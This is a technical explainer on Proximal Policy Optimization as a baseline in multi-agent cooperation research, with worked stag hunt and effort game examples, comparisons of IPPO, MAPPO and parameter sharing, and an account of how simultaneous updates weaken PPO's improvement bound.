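# Proximal Policy Optimization as the baseline in multi-agent cooperation experiments, and why its policies can oscillate

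## Two cooperation games and the PPO update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) presented it as a simpler substitute for an earlier method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games, with a single agent and no other learners. Researchers have since run PPO with several agents at once, and in cooperation experiments it is often the baseline for modified algorithms, many of which take account of risk. In some of these experiments, the PPO agents' policies keep swinging between cooperating and not cooperating.

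Such swings are hard to interpret without knowing what PPO maximizes and how far one update can move a policy. Two games small enough to work out by hand illustrate both.

### Games with several learners

The usual setting for these experiments is a Markov game. At each step, every agent observes the state of a shared environment and picks an action, and their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and actions. An agent's policy is its rule for acting, here always a set of probabilities over the available actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. Usually a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for a little less.

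A single agent's best policy is the one with the highest expected return, but when there are several agents, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. A best response is the policy with the highest expected return against given policies for everyone else. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A Nash equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, and the standard example, given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both betray each other. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves five years. Betrayal is the best response to either choice, so in the only equilibrium both betray and serve three years.

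*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) uses "cooperative" only for games in which all agents receive one joint reward. In these games, whatever raises one agent's return raises every agent's, and the difficulty is coordination. Many experiments on cooperation instead use mixed-motive games, where the agents' rewards overlap but are not identical. Commonly, each agent receives a shared reward minus a private penalty for its own effort. Each agent then benefits from the job being done but earns more if another agent does it.

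### The stag hunt and the effort game

Both games below have two players, two actions and a single decision per episode, so an agent's return equals its payoff.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026), a hunter earns 5 if both hunt the stag, −5 for hunting the stag alone, and 2 for hunting the hare whatever the other does. If the partner chooses Stag with probability q, the expected value of Stag is 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5, and the value of Hare is 2. The two are equal at q = 0.7, which is the indifference point, the partner's probability of cooperating at which an agent's two actions have equal expected value. The best response is Stag above this point and Hare below it. The indifference point is high because a hunter who chooses Stag over Hare gains 3 if the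 partner also chooses Stag but loses 7 if not.

Joint Stag and joint Hare are both Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunter picks Stag with probability 0.7 and earns 2 on average, the same as from Hare. Both players prefer joint Stag to the other two equilibria. But against a partner who picks Stag or Hare with equal probability, Stag earns 0 on average, so Hare is the better reply. Game theorists call joint Hare "risk-dominant" for that reason.

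*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti et al., 2026) uses a game with the opposite incentive, here called the effort game. Two players face a task that either can finish alone. If at least one works, both receive 1, and each player who works loses 0.4. Working therefore yields 0.6 for certain. Shirking yields 1 if the partner works and 0 if not, so its expected payoff is q, where q is now the probability that the partner works. The indifference point is q = 0.6, above which the best response is to shirk.

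| Game | Own action | Payoff if partner cooperates | Payoff if partner does not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stag | 5 | −5 | 10q − 5 |
| Stag hunt | Hare | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effort game | Work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Effort game | Shirk | 1 | 0 | q |

The effort game has two equilibria in which one player works and the other shirks, and a mixed one in which each works 60% of the time and the task goes undone in 16% of episodes. Qu and colleagues call the outcome with one worker and one shirker free-riding. The pair collects 1.6 in total, against 1.2 when both work, so free-riding is not wasteful in itself. It causes problems in cross-play, the evaluation of an agent with partners it did not train with, usually from other training runs. If two runs each end with one worker and one shirker, and the two shirkers are then paired, both get 0.

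In the stag hunt, cooperation is the riskier action. At q = 0.7 both actions average 2, but Stag gives either 5 or −5, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, while Hare always gives 2. In the effort game, shirking is the riskier action. At q = 0.6 it gives either 1 or 0, while work always gives 0.6. An agent that disliked variance in its own return would therefore lean towards Hare in the stag hunt, which works against cooperation, and towards work in the effort game, which favours it.

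The games also differ in how a partner's cooperation changes a player's incentives. In the stag hunt, Stag's payoff advantage over Hare is 10q − 7, which grows as the partner cooperates more, so cooperation by one player encourages it in the other. In the effort game, the advantage of working over shirking is 0.6 − q, which shrinks as the partner cooperates more, so cooperation by one player encourages the other to free-ride.

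### What one PPO iteration does

Policy gradient methods such as PPO adjust a policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, step by step in the direction that raises expected return.

At the start of each PPO iteration, the agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy held fixed and records every state, action and reward.

PPO then scores each recorded action by its advantage. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the expected return after taking a certain action in a state, minus the expected return from that state under the policy as a whole. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average. These expectations aren't known exactly, so PPO trains a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state, and compares outcomes with its predictions. In games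 with many steps, the estimated advantage is the sum of the prediction errors at the present and later steps, with less weight on the later ones. The error at each step is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the current state. In a game with a single decision, the estimated advantage is the payoff minus the critic's prediction.

Next comes the change to the policy. For each recorded action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy that collected the data. Before any change ρ equals 1. The simplest objective would be the batch average of ρ times the estimated advantage Â, which rises when good actions become more likely and bad ones less so. Schulman and colleagues replaced it with the clipped objective:

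L = average over the batch of min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

The clip function returns ρ if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the value that did best in the PPO paper's tests, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. In Murphy's version, which is easier to read, the term is Â · min(ρ, 1 + ε) for a positive advantage and Â · max(ρ, 1 − ε) for a negative one. Making a good action more than 20% more likely, or a bad one more than 20% less likely, therefore brings no further gain. Changes in the harmful direction still count in full.

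Clipping lets PPO train on the same data several times. Older policy gradient methods take one step per batch. Schulman and colleagues report that taking many unrestrained steps on one batch often leads to "destructively large policy updates", because the data come from the old policy and become less relevant as the new one moves away from it. PPO goes through each batch for several epochs, in small portions, then discards it and collects another with the new policy. On seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, lowered by one task on which the trained policy ended up far worse than a random one. Penalizing the distance between the old and new policies instead reached 0.74 at its best setting. These are single-agent results, so they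 show only that clipping helps when the environment doesn't change.

The full objective also subtracts the critic's squared prediction error and adds an entropy bonus. The bonus is a small multiple of the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. With two actions, entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same one and about 0.69 when it takes each with equal probability. The bonus keeps the agent trying both actions for longer. Schulman and colleagues left it out of their robot tests.

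*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the name PPO for any objective optimized in this kind of loop, but people usually mean the clipped one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the 2017 formula.

### One update by hand

Suppose a stag hunt policy learns only the probability p of choosing Stag, which starts at 0.5, and its partner cooperates with a fixed probability of 0.8. In ten episodes, the agent chooses Stag five times, and the partner joins four of those hunts. The agent receives 5 for each successful hunt, −5 for the failed one and 2 each time it chooses Hare, an average of 2.5 per episode. If the critic also predicts 2.5, the advantage is +2.5 for each successful hunt, −7.5 for the failed hunt and −0.5 for each Hare choice.

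The ratio ρ is p/0.5 for the Stag episodes and (1 − p)/0.5 for the Hare episodes. As p rises, both reach their limits, 1.2 and 0.8, at the same moment, when p = 0.6. Up to there the clipped objective, averaged over the ten episodes, works out to

L = p − 0.5,

which is 0 at the start and climbs by one unit per unit of p. That slope is the margin by which Stag beat Hare in the batch, an average of 3 against 2. Past 0.6 the successful hunts and the hares have hit their limits and no longer affect the slope. The failed hunt still does, because its advantage is negative and its probability is going up. The objective becomes

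L = 1 − 1.5p,

which falls. The maximum is therefore at p = 0.6, and that is where this batch directs the policy.

Without the clip, the objective would have stayed p − 0.5 for every value of p, and enough passes over the same ten episodes would have brought the agent close to always choosing Stag, based on five hunts.

In practice, an optimizer moves toward the maximum in steps. Suppose p is the logistic function of a parameter, which keeps p between 0 and 1, and each step moves the parameter by 0.4 times the slope of the objective. Six steps then take p through 0.525, 0.550, 0.574, 0.598, 0.621 and 0.587. The fifth step carries p past the clip limit of 0.6 and the sixth brings it back. The clip removes the incentive to go further, and here reverses it, but a step can still land beyond the limit.

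If every later batch reflected the partner's true odds and every update reached its maximum, p would rise from 0.6 to 0.72, then to 0.864, and then towards 1. This calculation holds the partner's q at 0.8. When the partner is also learning, q changes between batches, and the reasoning behind PPO's cautious steps no longer applies unchanged.

### Why PPO is risk-neutral

An agent is risk-neutral if it maximizes expected return regardless of the spread. The agent in the example chooses Stag every time, although it will lose 5 in one hunt out of five, because an average of 3 is more than 2. Ganguly and colleagues define risk-neutral play in the stag hunt as choosing Stag whenever q is at least 0.7, however wide the range of outcomes.

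The spread of payoffs drops out of the PPO update because the critic minimizes squared error, which makes the mean its best prediction, and the objective then averages the advantages over the batch. If the five Stag payoffs in the example were replaced with five certain payoffs of 3, every Stag episode would have an advantage of +0.5. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 the objective would still be p − 0.5, so the policy would be pushed in the same direction with the same force.

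The two cases do differ beyond the clipping limit. With certain payments of 3, the objective is flat after 0.6, and with the gamble it falls because of the failed hunt. Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a "pessimistic bound", but it is pessimistic about how much a change of policy will bring, not about risky payoffs. The pull is always back towards the old policy, whichever action that favors. If the partner joins in only three hunts out of five, so that Stag averages 1 and the critic predicts 1.5, the update lowers p. The maximum is then at 0.4, and below that point the successful hunts pull the policy back up, towards the gamble. A risk-averse agent would have no reason to resist a move to the safe action. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, and does not favor steady payoffs over variable ones.

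The entropy bonus is easy to mistake for an attitude to risk as well, since it keeps agents from committing. Its effect can be worked out exactly against a fixed partner. If c is the weight on the entropy, the policy that maximizes expected payoff plus bonus in the stag hunt chooses Stag with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10q − 7)/c)).

The payoffs enter the formula only through the difference between their averages, 10q − 7. At q = 0.8 the difference is 1, and the result is practically 1 for c = 0.01 and 0.73 for c = 1. Both results would be the same if Stag always paid 3. The bonus makes an agent's choices more random, but it doesn't make them depend on how much the payoffs vary. How much randomness it adds depends on the size of c relative to the payoffs. According to Murphy, single-agent implementations usually set c between 0 and 0.01, while purely competitive two-player games tend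 to need 0.05 to 2.

In their theory, Qu and colleagues use separate coefficients for risk aversion and entropy. With no risk aversion and an entropy weight of 0.2, their effort game still has both of its free-riding equilibria, but the players randomize between working and not working. Solving the equilibrium equations gives one player who works about 88% of the time and another who works about 20%.

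## How PPO is run with several agents and why it became the reference

In the worked example, one hunter learned while its partner's probability of choosing Stag stayed at 0.8. When both hunters learn, the experimenter must also decide how many networks to train, what information each receives and whose reward it learns from. Papers that report a "PPO" result differ in these choices, which determine whether an agent's partner keeps changing while the agent learns.

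### One policy for the team, or one per agent

The most direct way to extend PPO to several agents is to treat the team as a single agent. One policy receives every agent's observations and outputs a probability for each combination of actions, of which the stag hunt has four. Training is then ordinary single-agent PPO, with no partners adapting at the same time. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and four agents with four actions each already have 256. The multi-agent transformer, which Amato describes as a form of centralized PPO, chooses the agents' actions one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones, so it compares only four options per agent, or 16 in total. Each agent must then know what the agents before it have chosen, which requires communication or a central controller during play.

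A joint policy also needs a single reward. In a mixed-motive game the experimenter has to construct one, usually by adding up the players' payoffs, which removes the conflict between players that the game was meant to create. In the effort game, the total payoff is highest when one player works, so a joint policy trained on that total sends one player to work.

Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent its own actor (the policy network) and critic, both of which receive only that agent's observations. Each agent computes its own advantages, clips its own probability ratio and treats the other agents as part of the environment. All agents update after the same batch of episodes, so each agent's partners have changed by the next batch.

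Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) has the same kind of actors as IPPO, but its critic receives the state of the whole game during training. The agents can still act without that state, because PPO uses the critic only in training. The extra information does not stop partners from co-adapting, because the critic estimates the return under the policies that collected the batch, and all of those policies have changed by the next batch. In a game with a single decision and nothing to observe, such as the stag hunt, a whole-state critic receives no extra information, so MAPPO and IPPO become the same algorithm.

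Amato reports that centralized and decentralized critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions but behave differently in practice in larger games. A centralized critic's predictions become outdated more slowly as policies change, but they make policy updates noisier. A critic that receives only the true state can also be wrong when the agents have less information than that. In Amato's example, two agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and they can listen for unreliable clues. If the critic's only input is the tiger's position, its prediction is the same however much the agents have heard, so listening appears to have no value.

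In self-play, an agent trains with or against a copy of itself. If the copy is always current and the update uses both players' experience, this is the same as having all players share one network. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes this equivalence for competitive games in which the network also receives the player's identity. Other versions hold the copy fixed for a while before replacing it, or draw partners from a store of older copies, so the partner changes abruptly rather than with every update.

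| Arrangement | The policy receives | The critic receives in training | Does the partner change while the agent learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint policy | All agents' observations | All agents' observations | There is no separate partner |
| IPPO | Own observations | Own observations | Yes |
| MAPPO | Own observations | The whole state | Yes |
| IPPO or MAPPO with a shared network | Own observations, sometimes with the agent's number | As in IPPO or MAPPO | Yes, in step with the agent |
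| Self-play with a stored copy | Own observations | Either | Only when a new copy replaces it |

### What a shared network rules out

IPPO and MAPPO can both use parameter sharing, in which all agents use one actor and one critic. The update pools the agents' experience, so each episode yields one set of training data per agent. However, two agents with the same observation have the same action probabilities, so they cannot reliably take different roles.

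*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses the XOR game to show how sharing a policy can limit reward. Two players each pick one of two actions and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both use the same policy, which picks the first action with probability α, their choices differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5. Players with separate policies can learn to choose different actions every time.

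In the effort game, players who share a network work with the same probability p, so neither of the equilibria with one worker and one shirker can occur. If each player learns from its own payoff, the updates push p towards the indifference point, where each earns 0.6 on average. If both learn from the summed payoffs, the balance point moves to p = 0.8, where each earns 0.64 on average. If such a run shows no free-riding, an experimenter cannot attribute that to the training objective, because the shared network rules out free-riding by itself. Sharing rules out much less in the stag hunt, since both players take the same action in joint Stag and in joint Hare.

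Two players who took turns working would earn 0.8 each. Independent policies, shared or not, can't arrange this in a one-shot game, because when each player randomizes separately there is always some chance that both work or neither does. A joint policy can give probability one half to each assignment of who works, and separate policies can do the same if they observe the same coin flip. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) uses a shared coin flip to reproduce the two XOR solutions exactly, with no messages between agents.

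The usual remedy for identical behavior is to add each agent's number to its observation. Private randomness can also make agents act differently. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), PPO agents with a shared policy apply random masks that in effect rank them, and they solve every version of the XOR game they trained on. Often the agents' observations already differ enough to produce different behavior. In *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets*, Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz (2026) ran the same PPO controller in every van of a simulated fleet, and the vans made different choices because their battery levels, remaining time and nearby charging stations differed. They completed 98.6% of shifts on time across twenty cities, against 99.5% for a planner with knowledge of the future.

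Sharing one policy network among agents can help a great deal when they don't need distinct roles. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared MAPPO with and without sharing on ten battle maps from the video game StarCraft II. The shared version won more often on all ten, by less than one percentage point on the easiest and by 90.6% to 13.0% on a hard map called MMM2. But Fu and colleagues report that separate policies, or policies that receive the agent's identity, improve on MAPPO in many scenarios from StarCraft and a football simulator. The two findings are compatible because the XOR proof concerns what a shared policy can represent, while the StarCraft gap may reflect how much data each network gets, since a separate network learns from only one agent's experience.

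### How PPO caught up with off-policy methods

Before 2020, most academic work on cooperative teams used off-policy methods, which store old experience and reuse it for many updates. A standard one was QMIX, which learns a value for each agent's actions and combines them into a value for the team. PPO is on-policy and discards each batch after a few epochs. Velu, Yu and colleagues (2021) attribute the preference for off-policy methods to a common belief that they need much less data. Their article, *The surprising effectiveness of PPO in cooperative multi-agent games*, summarizes their own paper for a wider audience. The famous successes of large-scale training, such as the StarCraft player AlphaStar, had used more computing power than most university groups could access.

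Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO on sixteen maps of a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit with limited sight and the team fights the game's built-in AI. Their agents shared one actor and one critic, learned from the team's reward and used a clipping limit of 0.2. After 10 million steps on the map corridor, IPPO won 80% of test games, while a concurrent version of MAPPO won none. On 6h_vs_8z, IPPO won 60% and MAPPO 9%, and on the easy maps the two performed equally well. IPPO also beat QMIX on three difficult maps, though Yu and colleagues later judged its results worse than QMIX's overall.

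They also removed parts of the algorithm to find out which ones mattered. Without clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they examined. To test whether clipping helps only by slowing changes to the policy, they lowered the learning rate of the unclipped version, but this didn't produce the same gains. They suggest that clipping suppresses updates that would be catastrophic when other agents are changing too.

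Yu and colleagues then ran both IPPO and MAPPO on four benchmarks: StarCraft, simple particle worlds, Google's football simulator, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They retuned QMIX with a search as large as the one for PPO, which makes the comparison fairer than one against published scores. For Hanabi, though, they took the off-policy scores, including those of a method called SAD, from an earlier paper.

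| Task and measure | MAPPO | IPPO | Off-policy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, corridor (% won) | 100.0 | 98.4 | QMIX 84.4 |
| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z (% won) | 88.3 | 84.4 | QMIX 9.4 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m (% won) | 93.8 | 69.5 | QMIX 39.1 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 (% won) | 90.6 | 86.7 | QMIX 87.5 |
| Hanabi, 2 players (average score) | 23.89 | 24.00 | SAD 23.87 |
| Hanabi, 5 players (average score) | 23.04 | 20.75 | SAD 22.06 |

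In one football drill with three attackers, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts, against 77% for the strongest off-policy method and 8% for QMIX. The particle-world results were close. PPO did less well when training was short. When MAPPO was trained for only as many steps as RODE, another off-policy method, it won 51.6% of games on the MMM2 map, against RODE's 89.8%. It was still comparable or better on ten of the fourteen maps with RODE results.

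Much of the paper concerns the settings behind these scores, several of which depart from single-agent habit:

- Single-agent PPO commonly reuses a batch for tens of epochs. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 on difficult tasks and 15 on easy ones. With 15, MAPPO learned consistently worse policies on the StarCraft maps.
- They advise against splitting a batch into small portions. Using it whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps, and MAPPO solved none of the selected maps with a four-way split.
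- They recommend a clipping limit below 0.2. At 0.05 learning was slower on some maps but steadier, and it ended with consistently high scores. Limits of 0.2 and above often did worse.
- Rescaling the critic's targets by a running mean and standard deviation never hurt and often helped, especially in a particle task where returns ranged from below −200 to 0.
- Below a certain batch size final performance was poor, and above it extra data mostly wasted steps.
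- The critic did best with both the global state and the agent's own observation. Joining all agents' observations end to end made an input too large to be useful.

Yu and colleagues hypothesize that fewer epochs and tighter clipping work because they limit how far each agent's policy moves between batches, which makes it easier for the other agents to adapt. These 2021 results all come from games with discrete actions and shared rewards, mostly between identical agents, so they don't establish good settings for the stag hunt or the effort game.

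### PPO baselines in 2025 and 2026

PPO has since become the standard baseline. Amato, writing in September 2026, still calls some form of MAPPO the most widely used method with a centralized critic, and finds that IPPO and MAPPO usually perform similarly on the standard benchmarks. *MARPO* (2025) compares a new method with MAPPO on football and on SMACv2, a later version of the StarCraft benchmark. On football, the new method's main gain was faster learning early in training, after which it stayed competitive with MAPPO.

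Whether MAPPO or IPPO is the stronger baseline depends on the task. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents learn to redistribute resources across a network of centers, MAPPO's average reward over the last 100 of 30,000 episodes was −5.68, against −17.81 for IPPO. MAPPO was also ahead in five-player Hanabi, but IPPO was slightly ahead in the two-player game.

Comparisons with older methods can be harder to interpret. In *Quantum Frog* (2026), two players have to get through traffic together. MAPPO succeeded in 75% of games with one car and 17% with six. Independent Q-learning, an off-policy method in which each agent learns the values of its own actions, succeeded in 43% and 6%. The two algorithms differ in how they learn as well as in what the critic receives, so the margin can't be attributed to centralized training. All four MAPPO runs also ended with identical policies, so PPO with several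 learners does not always oscillate.

### PPO as a risk-neutral control

An experiment on risk aversion needs a baseline that ignores risk but is otherwise the same. PPO works for this because payoffs affect the policy through the estimated advantage. A modified algorithm can penalize bad outcomes there without changing anything else, including the network, episode collection, clipping and number of epochs. When the penalty's weight is zero, the algorithm is PPO. Any difference between the two sets of runs must then come from the objective or from chance.

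When partners adapt to each other, this logic applies to the pair. If both agents receive the penalty, each one's partner also behaves differently, so the result doesn't show whether an agent's own caution or its partner's caused the change.

Changing the advantages usually changes the size of the policy updates as well as how the objective ranks policies. If every advantage in the stag hunt batch from the worked example were doubled, policies would rank exactly as before, and the clipped objective would still peak at p = 0.6. But with the same step size, p would reach 0.598 in two steps instead of four, then overshoot to 0.643 instead of 0.621. A plot would show wider swings in the modified run, even though both runs favor the same policies.

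Many implementations normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This cancels any constant factor in the payoffs but makes the step depend on their spread. In the same batch, the standard deviation is 2.87, which reduces the objective's initial slope from 1 to 0.35. If Stag had paid a guaranteed 3, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 and the slope 2, nearly six times as steep for the same average gain. PPO's update remains risk-neutral in direction but not in size. Optimizers that rescale gradients, such as the widely used Adam, mask some of this effect.

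The entropy bonus causes a similar problem. If a modification halves the advantages and keeps the bonus's weight at 1, the agent's probability of choosing Stag against a partner with q = 0.8 falls from 0.73 to 0.62. This drop comes from added randomness, though it can look like caution.

Other modifications use more computation than the PPO run they are compared with, for example by training an extra network to imitate a harmful partner or collecting extra episodes for it. Some change the update itself. *MARPO* adds adaptive clipping to its main mechanism, so its margin over MAPPO measures the combined effect of both. The IPPO experiments on learning rates suggest that such differences are hard to correct afterwards, since a smaller learning rate did not make up for the missing clip.

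*Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods* (Hu, Hu and Liao, 2022) adds random noise to MAPPO's advantages and leaves the rewards unchanged. On the nine harder StarCraft maps, this raised the average win rate from 64.9% to 93.2%. Hu, Hu and Liao argue that MAPPO gives every agent the same advantage estimate, so an agent far from the action gets credit for a teammate's success, and that the noise keeps the policies from overfitting to such accidents. Whether or not they are right, a risk-sensitive method that also perturbs the advantages could beat plain MAPPO by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to risk.

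### One label, many baselines

The 64.9% average is for what Hu and colleagues call vanilla MAPPO, whose critic receives only the global state. Yu and colleagues' version, which adds agent-specific information to the critic's input and removes duplicates, averages 93.4% on the same maps. On corridor alone, published win rates for "MAPPO" are 0% in the IPPO paper's comparison, 3% in Hu and colleagues' and 100% in Yu and colleagues'. A new method that wins 90% of games there could therefore look much better or worse than MAPPO, depending on which result it is compared with.

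The term IPPO is no more precise. Amato notes that the standard implementations, and the impressive results, use parameter sharing, which makes the training partly centralized despite the name. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) instead gives each agent its own policy, critic and reward. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and the power sector, also gives each agent separate networks and calls this IPPO. In the effort game, the choice between shared and separate networks determines whether free-riding is possible.

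PPO baselines also differ in whether the policy can retain past observations. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) lists IPPO and MAPPO each with and without a recurrent network, which makes this possible, and treats the versions as separate baselines. Results also depend on details outside the formula for the clipped objective. In StarCraft, for example, Yu and colleagues feed the critic zeros and the agent's number once that agent's unit has died, which clearly beat leaving the input unchanged.

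Even two programs that claim to run the same single-agent algorithm can perform differently. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five PPO implementations on 56 video games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials and the other two in fewer than 15%, mainly because of small differences in the code. The researchers also repeated an earlier study using a different implementation of DDPG, one of its algorithms, and two of the three outcomes they tested flipped.

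## How simultaneous updates weaken PPO's improvement guarantee

PPO's clipping limit comes from a theorem about a single learner, proved for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method that PPO simplified. The theorem shows that small enough policy changes in an improving direction raise the expected return, assuming nothing else in the environment changes. IPPO and MAPPO keep the clipping but violate this assumption, because all agents update after the same batch.

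### The bound for a single learner

In the form that Sun and colleagues give, the theorem compares the expected return J of a new policy with a surrogate L, which the agent can estimate from old data. L is the old return plus the advantage that the new policy's actions would collect in the states the old policy visited. The bound is

J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4γξα² / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ξ is the size of the largest advantage. The policy change α is the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state. With two actions, this is just the change in one action's probability, so a move from 0.5 to 0.6 gives α = 0.1.

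The penalty accounts for the new policy visiting different states from those in the data. As steps shrink, the surrogate's gain falls in proportion to α but the penalty falls in proportion to α², so a small enough step in an improving direction must raise the true return.

At γ = 0.99, the guarantee covers only policy changes below about 0.005, even in the best case, because the surrogate can rise by at most 2ξα/(1 − γ). The stag hunt update worked out earlier had α = 0.1. PPO's updates are usually far larger than the theorem covers, so only experiments can show how well clipping works at that size.

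A game with a single decision has no later states, so γ = 0 and the penalty disappears. A hunter whose partner chooses Stag 80% of the time earns 2 + p on average, exactly as the surrogate predicts, however much p changes. So if an update lowers a learner's average reward in a one-shot game with two learners, the cause must be sampling noise or the partner's learning.

### What a learning partner changes

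Sun and colleagues divide the change in an agent's environment into an endogenous shift, caused by the agent's own update, and an exogenous shift, caused by the other agents' updates. The single-agent proof covers only the endogenous shift, because it assumes that an action in a given state has the same consequences before and after the update.

The stag hunt shows how each hunter's update affects A's payoff. Suppose hunter A chooses Stag with probability 0.5 and hunter B with probability 0.75. The indifference point is 0.7, so A's data favor Stag because B's probability is above it, and B's data favor Hare because A's is below it. A then raises its probability of choosing Stag to 0.6, while B lowers its probability to 0.65. A's surrogate predicts that A's payoff will rise by 0.05, from 2.25 to 2.30, but B's simultaneous update lowers it by 0.60, to 1.70.

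Smaller steps don't solve A's problem, because the damage from B's move shrinks only as fast as the benefit of A's own move. If both hunters move by d in these directions, A's payoff changes by −4.5d − 10d², which is negative for every positive d. With d = 0.01, A expects to gain 0.005 but loses 0.046.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to measure this kind of disturbance during training in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*. They compute a reward volatility index and a policy divergence index, which a language model uses to write demonstrations that disturb the other agents less.

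### Sun and colleagues' bound for several agents

For teams with a shared reward, Sun and colleagues derive a replacement for the single-agent bound. For any agent k in a team of N,

J(new) − J(old) ≥ [ U₁ + … + U_N − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

Each U is the surrogate gain from one agent's policy change, estimated on agent k's data. The change α is now the sum of all agents' policy changes, each averaged over the states in the data. If every agent changes its policy by the same amount, the penalty grows with the square of the number of agents, N, because the penalty has a factor of N and α is also proportional to N.

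Sun and colleagues present this as a guarantee of steady improvement for IPPO and MAPPO. It is weaker than the single-agent guarantee because the penalty is proportional to α rather than α². The U terms together can't exceed 2ξα, so the right-hand side can be positive only if γ is below 1/(N + 1), or one third for two agents. At γ = 0.99 with two agents, the penalty is at least 198 times the largest possible gain, whatever the step size. The theorem still shows that prediction errors shrink when all agents take smaller steps, and that larger teams need smaller steps.

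Clipping also limits changes to the joint policy less tightly as the team grows. IPPO and MAPPO clip each agent's ratio separately, but the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' probabilities. If every agent makes its part of a joint action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes 1.44 times as likely with two agents and 6.19 times as likely with ten.

| Agents | Joint ratio if each agent reaches 1.2 | Joint ratio if each agent reaches 1.05 | Limit per agent that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 |
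|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.10 | 1.095 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.28 | 1.037 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 1.63 | 1.018 |
| 27 | 137 | 3.73 | 1.007 |

The product of the agents' probability ratios reaches its extremes only when all agents move toward the same joint action. For example, if one agent's ratio is 1.2 and another's is 0.8, the product is 0.96. Sun and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted policy change by the number of agents.

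Their StarCraft experiments mostly support this advice. With a clipping limit of 0.1, the summed policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Returns at that limit rose steadily on all four maps and stayed higher than those at larger limits. With limits of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially with 10 or 27 agents. Limits between 0.03 and 0.08 worked well for the larger teams, while 0.01 made updates too small for teams of five and eight.

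Clipping also limited the ratios only loosely. On a map with five agents, some ratios passed 1.2 when the limit was set at 1.1, and some reached 1.6 when it was set at 1.3. The overshoot grew with the number of epochs, which fits Yu and colleagues' advice to use few of them. At high limits, Sun and colleagues saw learning stop too early. They plotted returns, win rates and the size of policy changes, which don't show whether policies reversed direction.

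### Two gains that add up to a loss

Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small game to show how updates that would each raise a shared reward on their own can lower it when made together. Both agents receive 2 if exactly one of them acts, 0 if neither acts and −1 if both act. If neither is acting, each can raise the reward from 0 to 2 by starting to act, but if both start at once, the reward falls to −1. Each agent's best reply is then to stop, and if both stop, the reward returns to 0. If both agents keep switching fully to their best replies at the same time, the cycle repeats forever.

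PPO's agents move only part of the way. If the agents act with probabilities x and y, the expected reward is 2x + 2y − 5xy, and an agent gains by acting more as long as its partner acts less than 40% of the time. Suppose both start at 0.2, where the reward averages 0.6. If both raise their probability by d, the reward becomes

0.6 + 2d − 5d².

The term 2d is the sum of the gains that the agents calculate separately. The term 5d² is the effect of their interaction, which neither takes into account. The reward is above its starting value for any positive d below 0.4 and is highest at d = 0.2, when both act 40% of the time and earn 0.8. If both switch immediately to acting every time, the reward drops to −1.

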